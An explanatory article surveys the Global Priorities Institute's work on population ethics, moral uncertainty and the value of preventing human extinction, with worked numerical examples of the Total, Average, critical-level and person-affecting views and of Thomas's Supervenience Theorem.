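# The Global Priorities Institute on Population Ethics, Moral Uncertainty and the Value of Preventing Extinction

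## Why the badness of extinction depends on population ethics

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good from an impartial point of view. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director, from 2017 to 2022 according to her home page. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that GPI under Greaves had created a community of academics interested in such questions. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy provided part of GPI's funding as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, and two of its grants totalled £2,395,000.

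One of GPI's main subjects was population ethics, the study of choices that affect which people will exist and how many. Greaves, Teruji Thomas, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen, Christian Tarsney and Elliott Thornley worked on it while on staff, and the philosopher Toby Ord wrote with some of them. Much of what they wrote bears on the practical question of how much it is worth to make human extinction less likely.

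Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent later generations from existing. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die in any case, many of them horribly and too soon, and that the difference seems to be whether others survive them. Theories of population ethics largely agree about the deaths, because the people who would die exist whatever happens, and cutting a good life short makes it worse. The theories disagree about whether the absence of later generations is a loss at all.

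More than welfare is at stake in human extinction. Mogensen notes that some philosophers think we should conserve humanity as we might a great work of art, while others, thinking of what humans do to animals, would not regret our disappearance. The theories below address only the value of the welfare that future people would have had if humanity had survived.

### The main theories and one example

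A population axiology ranks outcomes by how good they are, including outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people exist. Greaves's survey of the field, *Population axiology* (2017), states most of the candidate theories in terms of N, the number of people who ever live, and w, their average lifetime welfare. An outcome is a whole history, so people who have died count too.

- On the Total View, the value of an outcome is total welfare, N × w. This requires a zero point on the welfare scale, and philosophers usually put it where a life becomes worth living.
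- On the Average View, the value is w, however many people there are.
- On a variable-value view, the value is w × g(N), where g rises with N but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. Such a view resembles the Total View for small populations and the Average View for large ones.
- On a critical-level view, the value is N × (w − c). An added life improves the outcome only by the amount its welfare exceeds the level c.
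- On a person-affecting view, making people happy matters but making happy people does not, or not in the same way. Presentism is the version that counts only people who exist now. Necessitarianism counts only those who exist whichever option we choose.

Suppose 100 people have lived so far, including those now alive, with an average welfare of 5. If humanity survives, 1,000 more people will live at welfare 6, without lowering the welfare of the first 100. The table shows how much value survival adds on each view, and how much it would add if the 1,000 lived at welfare 4 instead. The variable-value row uses g(N) = 1,000N/(N + 1,000), one of many functions with the right shape.

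| View | 1,000 people at 6 | 1,000 people at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total View | +6,000 | +4,000 |
| Average View | +0.9 (from 5 to about 5.9) | −0.9 (from 5 to about 4.1) |
| Variable-value view | about +2,640 | about +1,690 |
| Critical-level view, c = 7 | −1,000 | −3,000 |
| Presentism or necessitarianism | 0 | 0 |

The same future can be a large gain, a small one, a loss or nothing, depending on the theory. The critical-level row is negative because c is set high; with c at 2, survival at welfare 6 would add 4,000. On the Average View, the value of survival depends on whether our descendants have higher average welfare than the people before them, so a future full of good lives can still make the world worse. The rows also don't share a unit, so comparing them can't show that survival matters more on the Total View than on the Average View. Combining the verdicts requires a common scale,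 a problem Greaves and Ord took up in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017) by averaging value over the theories.

The disagreement arises from the number of future people. On additive theories, such as the Total View, each life contributes its own fixed amount of value. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas describe how such theories support the argument that avoiding early extinction is overwhelmingly important, simply because the future could hold so many people. Non-additive theories need not support this argument.

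### Counting only some people

A strong intuition supports the zero in the bottom row. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". Most of us do not think a couple does wrong, or even misses a chance to do good, by not having a child who would have been happy.

Greaves shows how hard it is to turn the intuition of neutrality into a theory. On the obvious reading, adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. If so, a world with an extra person at welfare 5 and a world with the same extra person at welfare 100 are both as good as the original, and therefore as good as each other, yet the second is plainly better. This argument, made by the Oxford philosopher John Broome, pushes defenders of neutrality towards views that do not count some people's welfare.

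Presentism, the simplest of these, fails badly because it implies that a blissful future and a hellish one of the same size are equally good if everyone in them has yet to be born. Necessitarianism does better if the same people exist in both futures, because it counts people who exist under every option. But if extinction is a third option, those people no longer count, and the two futures are again equally good. Actualism counts everyone who does or will in fact exist, so its verdict on extinction depends on what happens. If humanity survives, its survival was worth 6,000 in the example above, and if it dies out, nothing was lost.

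Other philosophers count everyone in an outcome but consider only harm, which they measure by how far each person falls short of the best life open to them. On this view, survival at welfare 6 is neutral when the only alternative is extinction, because the 1,000 new people could not have had more. If a third option would have given them 8, survival at 6 involves 2,000 units of harm and extinction involves none, so the view ranks extinction above survival at 6, even though the 1,000 lives would be good. Greaves finds it implausible that we should avoid creating a very good life merely because it could have been better.

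She thinks the most serious problem for the simple harm view is a different one, the non-identity problem. Many choices that seem to harm future people instead change which people exist. A policy that leaves the world of 2200 poorer also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people of 2200 are individuals who would not otherwise have existed. If harming someone requires making them worse off than they would have been, the policy harms nobody, and a poor future is as good as a rich one with different people in it. The view could avoid this conclusion by treating outcomes with different populations as incomparable, but then a blissful future would not be better than a hellish one with different people in it.

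Few people think that adding miserable lives is neutral. According to the Asymmetry, we ought not to create bad lives, and we may create good ones but need not. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 newcomers would live at −10 and the other 990 would have good lives. If only the bad lives count, survival scores −100 and extinction is better. Any real future will contain some bad lives, so several writers have concluded that the Asymmetry favours extinction. Mogensen disputes this in a GPI paper, and between 2019 and 2023 Thomas built a theory of choice under uncertainty around the Asymmetry.

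### Whether existing can be better for a person

Person-affecting views rest on the widely appealing principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Whether the 1,000 people who would never exist lose anything by extinction depends on whether existing can be better for a person than never existing.

Many philosophers have thought it incoherent to say that existing can be better for someone than never existing, for a reason that Broome stated. If existing were better for Peggy, then never existing would have been worse for her. But had she never existed, there would have been no Peggy for it to be worse for. In 2022, Greaves and John Cusbert argued that this reasoning would also rule out comparisons that everyone in the debate wants to make. In one example, Connie does not exist but might have, with welfare 20 in one possible world and 10 in another.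 Everyone wants to say that the world where she gets 20 is better for her. But if nothing can be better for someone who does not exist, that is false in the actual world, where there is no Connie. On the natural assumption that such comparisons do not change from world to world, it follows that no world is better than any other for anyone who might not have existed, which includes all of us.

Greaves and Cusbert propose to read "better for Peggy" as a comparison between two ways things could go for her, which they call lives. Never being born is one such way, a "null life". Because the comparison is between lives, Peggy need not exist in both worlds for it to hold, just as a house could be free of a man who had never existed. Greaves and Cusbert claim only that metaphysics cannot settle whether a null life is better or worse than an ordinary one, or not comparable with it, and they leave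 that question to ethics.

If a good life is better for the person who has it than no life, the person-affecting principle no longer supports neutrality, because extinction is worse for the people who would have lived. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel explores a middle position on which a miserable life is worse for a person than not existing, but a happy life is not better. This position fits the Asymmetry well. *Glad to be alive* (2023) defends the claim that existence can be better than nonexistence for people who do exist. So a believer in neutrality can keep the view, but needs a substantive reason for it other than the fact that the unborn do not exist.

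### The Repugnant Conclusion

The Total View gives survival a large value without these complications, but a well-known objection is that it implies that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. More than ten trillion people with lives barely worth living, at welfare 0.1, would have a larger total.

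The other theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but have unwelcome implications of their own. In the earlier example of 100 people at welfare 5, adding one person in torment at −10 lowers the average to about 4.85, while adding 100 people with decent lives at 4 lowers it to 4.5. The Average View therefore implies that adding the tormented life is better. A critical level of 7 gives the same ranking, since the tormented life adds −17 to the total value and the decent lives add −300. Greaves calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. Variable-value views also imply it once the population is large enough. Critical-level theorists can soften it by lowering the level, but then a huge population with lives just above that level is better than any population of excellent lives, which is close to the Repugnant Conclusion. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*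 raises the same dilemma. It also examines views that replace the level with a range, within which an added life makes the outcome neither better nor worse nor equally good.

A short argument shows why the Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid. If a population has 1,000 people at welfare 100, adding a million people at welfare 1 without making anyone worse off seems to make things better, or at least not worse. Moving everyone to welfare 1.1 then seems better again, because it raises total welfare from 1,100,000 to 1,101,100 and removes all inequality. If "better" carries over from step to step, a population of about a million people at 1.1 is better than one of 1,000 at 100, and repeating the process with larger numbers gives the full Repugnant Conclusion.

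Rejecting the first step does not solve the problem. Philosophers and economists, notably Gustaf Arrhenius, have proved a series of impossibility theorems, each showing that no axiology meets every condition on a list of conditions that seem compelling. Several of Arrhenius's theorems replace the first step with a condition that rules out the Sadistic Conclusion. Parallel theorems hold for what we ought to choose, so we can't avoid the problem by no longer ranking outcomes as better or worse. Greaves concludes that choosing an axiology comes down to "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up". She also observes that every theorem so far includes a condition against the Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative, so that accepting it avoids all of them.

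In Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers and economists, including Greaves, MacAskill, Ord and Tarsney, agreed that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be adequate, that deriving the conclusion from plausible principles gives no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. The signatories did not endorse the conclusion or the Total View, and their reasons differed. Some think our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, or that we imagine ourselves in each population and prefer the one with more pleasant lives. Others doubt that "a life worth living" is well defined. On the signatories' view, implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to rule out the Total View, but they offer no argument for adopting it.

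Two of the signatories, Budolfson and Spears (2022), go further. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, they argue that no plausible axiology avoids the Repugnant Conclusion once we consider adding people to a population whose lives are already fixed. Even the Average View can imply it. Suppose 1,000 people in the past lived at −10. Adding ten people at welfare 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding a million at 0.1 raises it to about +0.09, so the Average View implies that adding the million barely good lives is better.

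Budolfson and Spears also think that population ethics matters less to policy than philosophers suppose, because rival theories often recommend the same thing. Their evidence comes from climate policy. They cite United Nations projections that the world would have about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion even if birth and death rates had immediately moved to replacement level, and they conclude that no feasible policy would change the population much in time. Extinction, however, would prevent all future people from existing, so agreement on climate policy gives little reason to expect agreement on extinction.

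### What lay people think about adding lives

Much of this argument rests on intuitions, so it helps to know who shares them. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, including Mogensen, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants.

Two of the experiments tested neutrality directly. In Study 2a, 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and then one more person, either extremely happy (+100) or extremely unhappy (−100). They rated the change from 1, much worse, to 7, much better, with 4 as the midpoint. The happy person scored 5.06 on average and the unhappy person 3.08. Both differ clearly from 4, and they lie about equally far from it. Study 2b, with 369 Americans, varied the starting world:

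| Starting world | Happy person added | Unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

Participants again thought it about as good to add the happy person as it was bad to add the unhappy one, and both judgments were weaker when the world was already full. Hardly anyone chose the option that the question made no sense. These results are evidence against the idea that neutrality, or the Asymmetry, is common sense, though Caviola and colleagues did not pre-register either study. In both studies, adding the happy person raised average happiness as well as the total, so the answers don't distinguish between the Total View and the Average View. The answers are also about which world is better, and someone can think a happy child makes the world better without thinking that anyone ought to have one.

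The same participants' verdict may not carry over to whole populations. In Study 1a, 474 people said on average that about 75% of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence. In Study 1c, 278 people were told that the happiness and the suffering were equally intense, and their average was still about 62%, although the most common answer was 51%. People who give suffering this extra weight could judge a future with both happy and unhappy people not worth having, even if it would be good on the Total View.

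Of the studies, Study 3a used population sizes closest to those relevant to extinction. Its 789 participants compared two civilisations, one ten times the size of the other, in which everyone was equally happy or equally unhappy. Someone who judged populations only by their average happiness would be indifferent between the two. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 (5.12 on a scale where 7 strongly favours the larger group), but the preference shrank as the numbers grew, and they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion (3.71). When everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller population at every size.

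David Reinstein, summarising two evaluations that The Unjournal commissioned, called the work a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about people's general views. The reversal at ten billion is a good place for that follow-up to begin, because some participants said they worried about overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out by giving each civilisation several Earth-like planets.

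## 2017 onwards: choosing when unsure which theory of population is right

The impossibility theorems show that every population axiology has some implication that most people find hard to accept. Greaves and Ord infer that an honest inquirer will be unsure which axiology is right, and they ask how that person should choose. Sometimes the theories agree. The Average View would favour survival, as the Total View does, because living standards have risen over the centuries and each further generation would raise the all-time average even if standards stopped rising now. Where the theories disagree, the person needs a rule for combining them.

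### Averaging over theories

The simplest rule, called My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory you find most likely. Greaves and Ord reject it. Someone who spreads her credence over many theories might have only 10% in her favourite, and the rule could then lead her to pick an option she is 90% sure is much worse than the alternative. It also gives her no reason to find out what the other theories imply, even one she finds almost as likely. And its advice depends on how we count theories. If we split the Total View into a hundred versions, one for each account of welfare, it may stop being anyone's favourite, although nobody's opinion has changed.

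Johan Gustafsson, one of the rule's main defenders, gave it up in 2022, as Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024). The rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory the person takes seriously.

Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty as decision theory treats uncertainty about facts. The expected moral value (EMV) of an option A is its value on each theory, weighted by one's credence p in that theory:

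EMV(A) = p₁V₁(A) + p₂V₂(A) + …

So the ranking depends on both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. You lock your bike even if the chance of theft on a given day is under 5%, because losing the bike would be far worse than the trouble of locking it. In the same way, a theory you think improbable can determine your choice if it implies that one option is vastly worse than another, while the other theories imply only small differences between them. Greaves and Ord say that such a theory "overpowers" its rivals.

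Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, think that what we ought to do depends on the moral truth, whether or not we know it, and not on our credences in moral theories. Greaves and Ord find this answer very unhelpful to anyone who is unsure which theory is right.

### Putting the theories on one scale

Averaging requires a common unit, and population axiologies don't come with one. Suppose outcome A has 4 people at welfare 50 and outcome B has 16 people at welfare 25. The average falls from 50 to 25 as we go from A to B, while the total rises from 200 to 400. With credence split equally between the Average View and the Total View, B seems to win:

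EMV(B) − EMV(A) = ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5

But we could just as well write the Average View's values as 50 million and 25 million. The view would still rank every outcome the same way, with the same ratios between differences, but A would now win easily. Unless something fixes the exchange rate between the theories, EMV gives no answer. This is the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and Greaves and Ord describe three ways of solving it.

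A content-based comparison starts from something two theories agree on. The Total View and presentism both value the welfare of people who already exist, but differ over whether future people's welfare counts too. A natural way to compare them is therefore to give a year of healthy life for an existing person the same value on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this method works only for theories with enough in common, and is little help in comparing, say, utilitarianism with Kantian ethics.

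A structural comparison uses only the pattern of the numbers each theory assigns to options, regardless of what the theory values. One version rescales the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for each. Another, which Ord and MacAskill developed with Owen Cotton-Barratt, equalises the variance. The aim is to give theories equal influence when we have equal credence in them. It is hard to choose the options over which to measure the spread. If we use only those available today, the exchange rate between theories changes from one decision to the next. If we use all possible options, we need some way of weighting infinitely many of them.

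On the universal-scale approach, moral theories already assign values on a single scale. The Average View then has many versions, which rank everything the same way and differ only in how much they imply is at stake, and a person has some credence in each. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord suggest an approach of this sort in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which also defends the averaging method. Critics doubt that two theories with identical rankings are really rivals, or that we could ever have evidence for one over the other.

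### How the Total View overpowers its rivals

Greaves and Ord's main result holds for any of these exchange rates, so long as the rate stays the same as the population grows. In their extinction case, we can do nothing, which they call Safe, or take an action called Risky that slightly improves the lives of everyone now alive but adds a small probability p that no further generation will exist. If N future people would live at average welfare w, and the benefit to present people is b, the Total View values Safe above Risky by

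p × N × w − b

The Total View favours Safe by an amount that grows without limit as N grows. Presentism and necessitarianism favour Risky, but only by b, however many people might come later. The Average View and variable-value views may also favour Risky, but only up to a fixed limit. Multiplying a theory's values by a constant, or giving it a larger credence, raises that limit but doesn't remove it. So for any credence in the Total View above zero, there is a future large enough for EMV to favour Safe.

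The same thing happens when we add one person whose life is good but below average. If the existing population has an average of 10 and the newcomer has 2, the addition is a gain of 2 on the Total View, whatever the population size. On the Average View, it is a loss of 1 if there were 7 people before, and of 0.001 if there were 7,999. EMV therefore tends to agree with the Average View in small populations and the Total View in large ones, while a variable-value view does the reverse. In a third case, about settling other planets, the value at stake on the Total View grows with the number of settlers, while the value that other theories count against settlement stays bounded.

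The result covers only theories that rank all outcomes completely on a numerical scale and whose rankings do not depend on which outcome actually happens. This excludes actualism and any view on which some populations are incomparable. To resist overpowering, a theory would have to favour Risky more and more strongly, without limit, as the threatened future gets bigger. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious candidate other than critical-level views meets this condition.

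The simple version of the Asymmetry does meet it, however. In the earlier example with 10 bad lives per thousand, a view that counts only those lives gives 100 units against survival, while the Total View gives 5,840 in favour if everyone else has a welfare level of 6. Both figures grow in proportion to the population, so neither theory outweighs the other merely because the future is large. At a one-to-one exchange rate, survival is favoured unless one's credence in the asymmetric view is more than about 58 times one's credence in the Total View. A future with more suffering would lower that figure.

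### Whether real futures are large enough

A result about the limit could be irrelevant to populations of realistic size, so Greaves and Ord work through a numerical example. They use the content-based exchange rate and consider an agent who has credence only in the Total View and a person-affecting theory. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people living in each century, which makes 7 × 10¹³ future lives. They also suppose that the present generation can cut the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if each person gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. This would save 7 × 10⁸ lives in expectation, and the total sacrifice by 7 billion people would equal the welfare of 7 × 10⁶ lives.

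On the person-affecting theory, the sacrifice is a loss of 7 × 10⁶. On the Total View, it is a gain of 7 × 10⁸ minus that loss, so the net gain is 99 times as large as the loss. EMV therefore favours the sacrifice if the agent's credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting theory.

The figure depends heavily on how long humanity can expect to last:

| Expected years remaining | Expected lives saved | Net gain on the Total View, as a multiple of the cost | Credence needed in the Total View, relative to the person-affecting theory |
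|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 million | 0 | none is enough |
| 100,000 | 70 million | 9 | about 11% |
| 1 million | 700 million | 99 | about 1% |
| 10 million | 7 billion | 999 | about 0.1% |

With an expected span of 10,000 years, the gain equals the loss, so the Total View ranks the options equally and any credence in the person-affecting theory is enough to reverse the choice. Greaves and Ord call a million years, if anything, very conservative. The average mammal species lasts one to two million years, and a small credence in much longer futures can raise the expected span considerably. But a steady extinction risk of 1% per century would give an expected span of only about 10,000 years, so the argument depends on some confidence that the risk will fall well below that.

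The model treats extinction as the absence of later generations and ignores the deaths of people now alive. Including those deaths would change little here, because a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving 7 billion people is worth at most 70,000 lives, compared with the 7 million lives given up.

The gap between the theories is far larger for space settlement. Suppose present people accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century, and this leads to settlements on 100,000 planets, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The gain from settlement on the Total View is then 100 million times the loss on the person-affecting theory.

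Greaves and Ord say that overpowering is no longer assured under structural comparisons. If Safe and Risky are the only options and we scale each theory so that its best and worst options are equally far apart, the stakes are the same on both theories. We should then choose the option favoured by the theory with the larger credence, so a 1% credence in the Total View makes no difference. Measuring the spread over a wider set of options can restore overpowering, but only on some versions of the method. The 99-to-1 figure therefore depends on the content-based exchange rate as much as on the size of the future.

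### Critical levels

Critical-level views have unbounded stakes too, and they can point the other way. When a person has credence in several of them, EMV merges them into one. If she has 40% in the Total View, whose level is zero, and 10% in a view with level α, their joint contribution for N people at average welfare w is

0.4 × N × w + 0.1 × N × (w − α) = 0.5 × N × (w − α/5)

The decision-maker should act as if she had 50% credence in a single view with a critical level of α/5. In large populations this merged view outweighs the others, and it need not be the Total View.

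Greaves and Ord expect the difference to matter little in practice, because they think future people will probably have welfare above any plausible merged level. The verdict reverses if future lives are mediocre or if the person has a lot of credence in a high critical level. With 10% credence in the Total View and 40% in a critical level of 10, the merged level is 8. A future at welfare 6 then counts as a loss, which grows with the number of people in it.

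It therefore matters how much credence critical-level views deserve. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, a 2024 GPI working paper accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Thornley argues that they deserve less than they get. His argument also covers views with a range of critical levels. All these views subtract something once for each life, so applying them requires saying where one life ends and another begins.

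In his main example, Emile has a stretch of life worth 5 and then enters a machine that replaces some of his cells with those of a new person, Leah. Whoever walks out has a stretch worth 4. If that person is still Emile, subtracting a critical level of 4 from his life gives 9 − 4 = 5, which is better than Emile living a life worth 8 (8 − 4 = 4). If it is someone else, the critical level is subtracted twice, giving (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1, which is worse than Emile living a life worth 6 (6 − 4 = 2). As the machine's dial is turned to replace more cells, replacing a few more must at some point cause this drop. On the Total View, the value is 9 at every setting.

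A defender could let the subtraction grow gradually as the person who walks out resembles Emile less. But then, if a scientist could either copy Tutankhamun or create a new and slightly happier person, which was better could depend on how closely the copy's memories matched the pharaoh's. Alternatively, a defender could say that any break in physical continuity ends a life for good. Then a wonderful life that went out of existence and came back often enough would count as many very short lives, each with its own subtraction, and could rank below a population of awful lives.

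Thornley admits that his opponents can reply that identity matters a great deal on their view, so a large drop is to be expected. That reply seems fair for the machine but less convincing for the blinking lives, where nobody would notice the difference. His argument also doesn't help against person-affecting views, which he challenges in a separate paper.

He illustrates the practical effect with a choice between two ways of granting £1 billion. There is a 10% chance of extinction this century, and otherwise 10¹⁶ future people with an average welfare of 10. One grant cuts the risk to 9.9%, and the other raises average welfare to 10.01 if humanity survives. (Thornley's text puts the reduced risk at 9.99%, but his calculation uses 9.9%, and the result depends on that figure.) On the Total View, the first grant adds 10 × 10¹³ in expected value and the second adds 9 × 10¹³. With a critical level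 of 4, the first adds 6 × 10¹³, because each extra life is worth 6 instead of 10, while the second still adds 9 × 10¹³. Moving credence towards the Total View therefore favours survival over trajectory change (improving the future given that humanity survives).

### Insurance or Pascal's mugging

Overpowering also brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. A person with 1% credence in the Total View and 99% in the Average View might face the earlier choice between ten billion people at welfare 100 and a huge population at welfare 0.1. If the exchange rate is set so that both theories give the same value to raising the welfare of those ten billion, EMV ranks the huge population higher once it reaches about a thousand trillion people. That is a hundred times the size needed under the Total View alone, and the person is 99% sure that the huge population is worse.

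Greaves and Ord call this the Effective Repugnant Conclusion. EMV implies a weaker version, in which the lives are barely above the merged critical level, but the two versions are almost the same for someone whose merged level is near zero. Greaves and Ord suggest that the conclusion is a little easier to accept under EMV than under the Total View, because most of the theories that rank the small population higher do so by a modest amount. They don't expect this to satisfy people who found the original conclusion repugnant.

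The structure resembles that of a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you like. However unlikely you think he is to deliver, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet maximises expected utility. Most of us think you should keep the wallet. If that is right, expected value goes wrong when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous, and EMV may go wrong for the same reason.

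Greaves and Ord reply that Pascal's mugging gives us no reason to stop insuring our houses, even though the chance of making a claim is well under 1%. Any fix to decision theory, they argue, should affect only extreme cases. They think the realistic choice about extinction is like insurance, since the Total View has serious defenders and an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in it or in critical-level views. The Effective Repugnant Conclusion is more like the mugging, because it follows from any nonzero credence in the Total View.

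The reply is persuasive for someone who accepts that 1% floor, but Greaves and Ord's own example needs a credence of about that size, so the reply may not work for anyone whose credence is lower. They also grant that a reader could reasonably take overpowering itself as a reason to reject EMV.

Every known solution has drawbacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, ignoring tiny probabilities requires an arbitrary threshold, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Capping value implies that saving one person can matter less because we have already saved others. A direct argument for letting tiny probabilities count compares helping one person out of n, chosen at random, with a 1-in-n chance of helping all of them slightly more. The second option gives everyone better prospects, even though it becomes almost certain to help nobody as n grows. But accepting such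 gambles without limit commits us to preferring some gambles to every one of their possible outcomes. The entry leaves the question open.

### Bargaining instead of averaging

GPI's researchers also explored a method that needs no exchange rate. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model the decision as a negotiation between parts of the agent, each committed to a different theory. They borrow a solution from the mathematician John Nash. For each option, take its value on theory i, subtract the value dᵢ that the theory assigns to a breakdown of the talks, raise the result to the power of the credence pᵢ, and multiply across theories:

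(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

The agent chooses the option with the largest product. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million changes every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and larger numbers don't give a theory more influence over the choice.

The bargaining is hypothetical, so someone has to stipulate what would happen if it broke down. One candidate is the worst available outcome according to each theory. With that choice and only two options, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), an earlier draft of the paper, shows that the method recommends a lottery in which each theory's preferred option has a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. An agent with 1% credence in the Total View and 99% in a person-affecting theory would give Safe a 1% chance, however many future people were at stake.

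Low-credence theories do better when several issues are on the table. In the draft's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Her credence is split between total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. These are the values of each combination, with total utilitarianism first:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
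|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Each choice comes down to a coin toss if made separately, but the method picks the compromise in the top right when the choices are considered together. This compromise follows each theory on the issue that is most important under that theory. With these values, the whole donation goes to reducing extinction risk even when her credence in total utilitarianism is as low as 5%, and at 1% there is a 20% chance that it does. So the method is sensitive to how much an issue matters within a theory, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that it is not fully immune to domination by improbable theories.

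They regard bargaining's dependence on how we group decisions as a serious fault, since nobody can consider every choice of a lifetime at once. EMV avoids this fault when the issues are separable. Bargaining also does not quite capture the common wish to split a donation between causes when unsure. It recommends splitting, but it ranks a suitably weighted lottery for the whole sum as equally good, which few people who want to split would accept.

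The 2019 draft tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of EMV. The published paper leaves open whether bargaining is better or worse than EMV with structural comparisons. Neither method uses the content-based exchange rate behind the 99-to-1 figure, so anyone who adopts either can't rely on that figure to justify paying for a lower risk of extinction.

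## 2019 to 2023: Thomas on the Asymmetry under uncertainty

We can only change the odds of extinction, so any method of combining moral theories requires each theory to apply to gambles. On the Total View, we maximise expected total welfare. On the Asymmetry, we ought not to create bad lives, and may but need not create good ones. This gives no rule for gambles, because it covers only people whose lives would certainly be bad or certainly be good, and no real child's life is certain to be either. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, knew of no worked-out view that combined the Asymmetry with a plausible account of uncertainty, and set out to build one.

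### Why minimising harm fails

The best-known theory of the Asymmetry at the time was the Harm Minimization View, which the philosopher Michael McDermott developed in 1982. It is a version of the harm view described earlier, on which harm is how far a person falls short of the best life open to them. Non-existence counts as zero, and we ought to choose the option with the least total harm to those who exist under it. The view yields the Asymmetry because creating someone at −1 does one unit of harm, while neither creating someone at 1 nor leaving that person uncreated does any.

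The obvious way to extend it to risk is to minimise expected harm. Thomas tests this rule on a possible person, Eve, whose welfare would be 100 if a tossed coin landed heads or tails and −1 if it landed on its edge. Creating her carries a tiny expected harm and not creating her carries none, so the rule implies that we ought not to create her. Since any child might have a bad life, the rule amounts to a general ban on having children.

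We could compare people's expected welfare instead, but then we must decide how to treat the chance that they never exist. If nonexistence counts as zero welfare, failing to create a happy person becomes a harm, and the view moves closer to the Total View. If we look only at how well off people would be if they existed, a life at −10 that is certain to exist ranks above a tiny chance of a life at −11.

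Even without risk, the Harm Minimization View favours extinction, because any long future will contain some bad lives. In Thomas's example, we can either create no one or create Eve and Cain at 10 and Abel at −1. Only Abel suffers harm, so on this view we ought to create no one.

### From risky choices to certain ones

Thomas shows that the verdicts about the coin and about Abel are either both right or both wrong. He relies on three principles, each describing when two choices must get the same answer.

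- **Personwise Supervenience:** two choices are alike if, for each person, every combination of welfare levels across the options is equally probable in both.
- **Statewise Supervenience:** two choices are alike if, in each possible state of the world, the same number of people face each combination of welfare levels. It doesn't matter who they are.
- **Scale Invariance:** it makes no difference if we multiply the population by adding, for each person, the same number of others with exactly the same prospects.

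Take the choice between creating no one and creating three people at 10, 10 and −1. By Statewise Supervenience, we can let the bad life fall to a different person in each of three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Cain | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Abel | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Each person now has a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of −1. By Personwise Supervenience, we can rearrange each row so that all three get −1 in the same state. They then have identical fates, so by Scale Invariance we can replace them with one person who faces the same gamble. So creating the group is permissible if and only if creating that one person is.

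The Supervenience Theorem generalises these steps. If a theory satisfies the three principles, its verdicts on risk-free choices are enough to determine its verdicts on all risky ones, as are its verdicts on choices that affect only one possible person. The proof covers gambles with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. A theory that maximises total welfare in risk-free cases must maximise expected total welfare in risky ones. Thomas explained in a talk at GPI in September 2019 that a theory that maximises average welfare in risk-free cases must maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, which is not the same as expected average welfare.

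Now suppose Eve's coin has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on its edge. Creating her must be treated like creating a million people, one of whom has a slightly bad life. Anyone who thinks it permissible to have a child despite a small risk of a bad life must therefore permit a future in which a small share of lives are bad. This is a strong reply to the claim that the Asymmetry favours extinction. It doesn't refute the Harm Minimization View, because that view is consistent with all three principles, but anyone who accepts both the view and the principles must also accept the ban on having children.

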